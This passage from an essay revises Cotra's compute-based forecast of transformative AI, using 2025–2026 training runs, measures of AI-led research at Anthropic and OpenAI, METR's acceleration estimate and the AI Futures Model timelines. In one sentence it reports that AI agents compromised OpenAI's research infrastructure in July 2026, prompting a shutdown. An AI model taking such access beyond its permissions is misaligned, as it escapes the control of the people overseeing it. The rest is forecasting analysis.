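If a developer uses a certain amount of compute and does not get TAI, the simplest response is to remove all the probability on requirements below that amount, then divide each remaining probability by their total so that they add up to 100% again.

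We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming that each anchor's distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. That width is invented, but the medians and weights are Cotra's. With threefold yearly gains, Grok 4 is about one order of magnitude above the lifetime median, so that anchor loses 71% of its probability, or 3.5 of its 5 percentage points. Grok 4 is nearly two orders below the short-horizon median, so that anchor loses 17%, or 3.4 of its 20 points. The genome and medium-horizon anchors lose about a quarter of a point between them.

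The probability removed totals about 7%, close to the 8% that Cotra's model puts below 10^29 FLOP. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.93, so that they sum to 1, raises the weight on the medium-horizon anchor from 30% to 32% and the chance that the requirement is above the evolution anchor from 10% to 11%. The largest known training run therefore changes Cotra's distribution very little, because she put little probability on requirements that low.

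The effect on the date is also small. At her original growth rates, removing 8% lowers the chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 from 46% to 41% (38 divided by 92). But those growth rates are inconsistent with the calculation, because Grok 4 reaches 10^29 only if algorithms have improved about threefold a year. That faster rate weakens the lowest anchors, but it also makes the higher requirements affordable sooner, by about ten years in the worked example, so the forecast as a whole moves earlier.

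### How the low anchors can survive

Removing all the probability below a run's compute assumes that a developer with enough compute would certainly have produced TAI. If the developer had only an even chance, because the data or the training tasks could have been wrong, the absence of TAI is twice as likely if the requirement is above the run's compute as if it is below. The 7% then falls to about 3.7% instead of zero.

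Given Karnofsky's concern about a shortage of suitable training tasks, there is a serious possibility that a different training run of the same size would have done much better than Grok 4's, but nobody knows whether it would have.

Each distribution is also wide, so a run can pass an anchor's median without ruling the anchor out. In the example, 29% of the lifetime anchor's probability remains after a run twelve times its median. A run would have to reach about 2×10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms to eliminate 95% of that anchor's probability.

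A training run that a developer could have done but didn't provides no evidence about the compute requirement. In December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so that data centre could have repeated Grok 4's run in about five weeks. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate would total about 1.4×10^28 FLOP, or 27 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

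Much of the world's computing power is also outside the companies most likely to attempt such a run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving customers. The five best-resourced developers combined probably used less than half.

Developers may also slow development for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. When OpenAI later restricted work on its Astra model, other models used about 85% of the freed compute, so total use hardly changed but less went to the most capable system. If such delays become common,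 the absence of TAI will be weaker evidence.

### AI systems that do AI research

In 2022, Cotra set the bar for TAI at automating most AI research, so the work AI systems do inside AI companies is now the most relevant record of their abilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

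The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "Led", Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work measured, but it did not reach full autonomy in any of it.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. One copy of Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy assigned the level. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take. Claude judged its own role, so the exact figure could be well off, but a consistent bias would not easily produce a rise from under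 1% to 26% in six months.

OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks that researchers give them. A second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) gives their success rates without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not all research. Part of the rise may come from better choices about which tasks to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. Success also varies by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

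The agents were weaker at deciding what to work on. In OpenAI's September data, very little of what they wrote was high-level planning, and researchers interviewed for the November post complained about the agents' judgment. Those researchers said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

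### Whether research has sped up

A system can do a large share of research work without speeding up progress if something else limits the research. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating this at Anthropic, with access to internal test results, compute records and about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

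METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgment.

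The result surprised some well-informed forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by a return to the old rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

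In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a larger conclusion from METR's estimate, using the same two factors as her 2020 model, training compute and algorithms. If effective compute is growing twice as fast and growth in training compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two and a half to three times as fast, or two to three times after allowing for uncertainty.

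Algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' time. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so making progress two to three times faster requires speeding up human work by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because each step of the estimate allows a wide range and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

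The same reasoning changes where the newest systems belong among the anchors. On the measured trends, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. Such indexes use a logarithmic scale, so twice that pace means 15 × 15, or 225-fold, growth a year. If training compute still grows fivefold, algorithms must provide the other 45-fold. After one such year, a run of 10^27 FLOP would be equivalent to about 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms (243 × 45 × 10^27), which is the short-horizon median.

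That is probably too high. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, where gains come most easily. A pace 1.4 times the old one would imply only about ninefold algorithmic progress. But if AI has made algorithms improve much faster, training runs since 2025 may already have tested part of the short-horizon anchor as well as the lifetime anchor.

### Two bars for transformative AI

The systems of 2026 had not met the bar Cotra set in 2022, since people still led most of the work at Anthropic and supervised the rest. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents, which implies that the agents were very valuable, though less so than the whole team.

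Cotra has since divided the route to full automation into stages, in *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026). The first is "adequacy", the point at which machines could make any progress in a field without people. A company could pass adequacy and remain far from full automation as she defined it in January, because machines that could move research forward only very slowly on their own would still leave people doing most of the useful work.

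Cotra's original bar, economic transformation, was much further away. AI may write code for the next model years before it speeds up the whole economy. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. She proposes measuring that transformation by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year.

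Whether a training run fell short depends on how "transformative" is defined. Under the economic definition, it may take several years after training to find out whether a system was transformative. The 2026 models had been in use for months at most, so the absence of an economic transformation is weak evidence that their training compute was insufficient.

### Early or on time

Cotra's 2020 model makes no forecast about systems weaker than TAI. If a system leads a quarter of AI research, it seems natural to infer that the compute requirement is low, but the model can't support or reject that inference. A system trained on the equivalent of 10^30 FLOP used a tenth of the required compute if TAI needs 10^31, and a hundred-millionth if TAI needs 10^38. Most people would find its research ability more surprising in the second case, but the model doesn't assign a probability to that ability in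 either case.

To get a likelihood ratio, we must also assume how far short of the requirement such a system should be. If an AI system can lead a quarter of research with a hundredth of the compute that TAI needs, then a system with that ability at 10^30 FLOP implies a requirement of about 10^32 FLOP, which is nearest to the short-horizon median. If it can do so with a ten-thousandth, the requirement is about 10^34 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon median. Both fractions are invented, and the brain estimates don't help to choose between them.

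The GPT-N anchor that Cotra added in 2022, for a brain-sized language model, comes closer to a prediction. It requires about 3×10^29 FLOP. Assuming efficiency triples each year, Grok 4 had reached about 40% of that, and a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to 7×10^29 FLOP. AI systems therefore began to lead research at roughly the effective compute where she thought a language model might automate most of it. This supports her decision to add the anchor, but only weakly, because she had not forecast partial automation, and a critic could equally point out that compute above the median had not yet automated most research.

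### A model that starts from observed abilities

The AI Futures Model, from the group that published *AI 2027*, links compute to what existing systems can do. It keeps the idea of effective compute but uses measured trends instead of comparisons with the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that codes well enough that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

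The original version used METR's time horizons. Forecasters guessed the length of the tasks an Automated Coder would have to complete, extended the trend to that length, and read off the effective compute needed. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also adopted a faster trend. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

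Nobody knew which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder required an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

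People can check each of these numbers before TAI arrives, so the forecast can fail early. If the uplift is not close to 3 after five months, at least one of the estimates was wrong. Cotra's 2020 model provides no such test of its compute requirement.

But the forecast depends on the measurement of uplift, and estimates of uplift vary widely. A METR study of software developers had found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4. If the present uplift were 10, the figure Cotra later inferred for research work in general, the excess over 1 would have to grow only from 9 to 19, which would take about five and a half months instead of 21.

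METR's assessment moved the group's forecasts by a similar amount. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of that scenario. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had previously given only a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029.

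If measured trends continue, the largest training run of 2027 would use about 1.3×10^28 FLOP, equivalent to 3×10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is the measure Cotra uses. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast is right, that is enough for the lower bar, so the requirement is near or below Cotra's short-horizon median. Faster algorithmic progress in 2026 and 2027 would raise the 2020 equivalent.

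Other forecasters look at the same systems and reach much later dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the economist Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Better measurement may not end such disagreements soon, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

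### What the largest run of 2030 could settle

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run of 2030 will use about 1.6×10^30 FLOP. If algorithms also improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, that run will be equivalent to one of roughly 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is above the medians of four of Cotra's six anchors. On the present trend, the run would cost around $260 billion, close to Cotra's ceiling on spending, so the largest run may well use less compute than this.

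The table continues the earlier example and uses the same invented width for each anchor. It assumes that developers do this run, that they use the compute well, and that people can tell by then whether the result is transformative.

| Anchor | Weight in 2020 | After Grok 4 | If TAI arrives by 2030 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 18% | 37% | 1% |
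| Genome | 10% | 11% | 17% | 5% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 32% | 41% | 25% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 16% | 2% | 29% |
| Evolution | 10% | 11% | 0% | 21% |
| None of these | 10% | 11% | 0% | 21% |

If TAI arrived by 2030, that would nearly rule out the long-horizon and evolution anchors as estimates of the compute TAI needs, though the evolution anchor would still be correct as an upper limit. It would do little to show whether the short-horizon or medium-horizon anchor is more accurate. It would also add little support for the lifetime anchor, because training runs in the 2020s had already reached that anchor's median without producing TAI.

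If such a run did not produce TAI, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would lose almost all their probability. The medium-horizon anchor would keep a quarter of the total, and most of the rest would move to requirements that nobody could afford for years. If a much larger run also failed, it would threaten the premise that enough compute leads to TAI. After a failed run equivalent to 10^41 FLOP, the evolution anchor's median, the chance that none of the anchors is high enough would rise to about 62%. Cotra's model allows a run that large only late in the century.

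The results for 2030 depend on the rate of algorithmic progress as much as Grok 4's placement does. If compute needs had halved only every 2.5 years, the same run would be equivalent to 2.5×10^31 FLOP. In that case, if TAI arrived by 2030, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would together have about four-fifths of the probability. If it didn't, the probability of the medium-horizon anchor would barely change.
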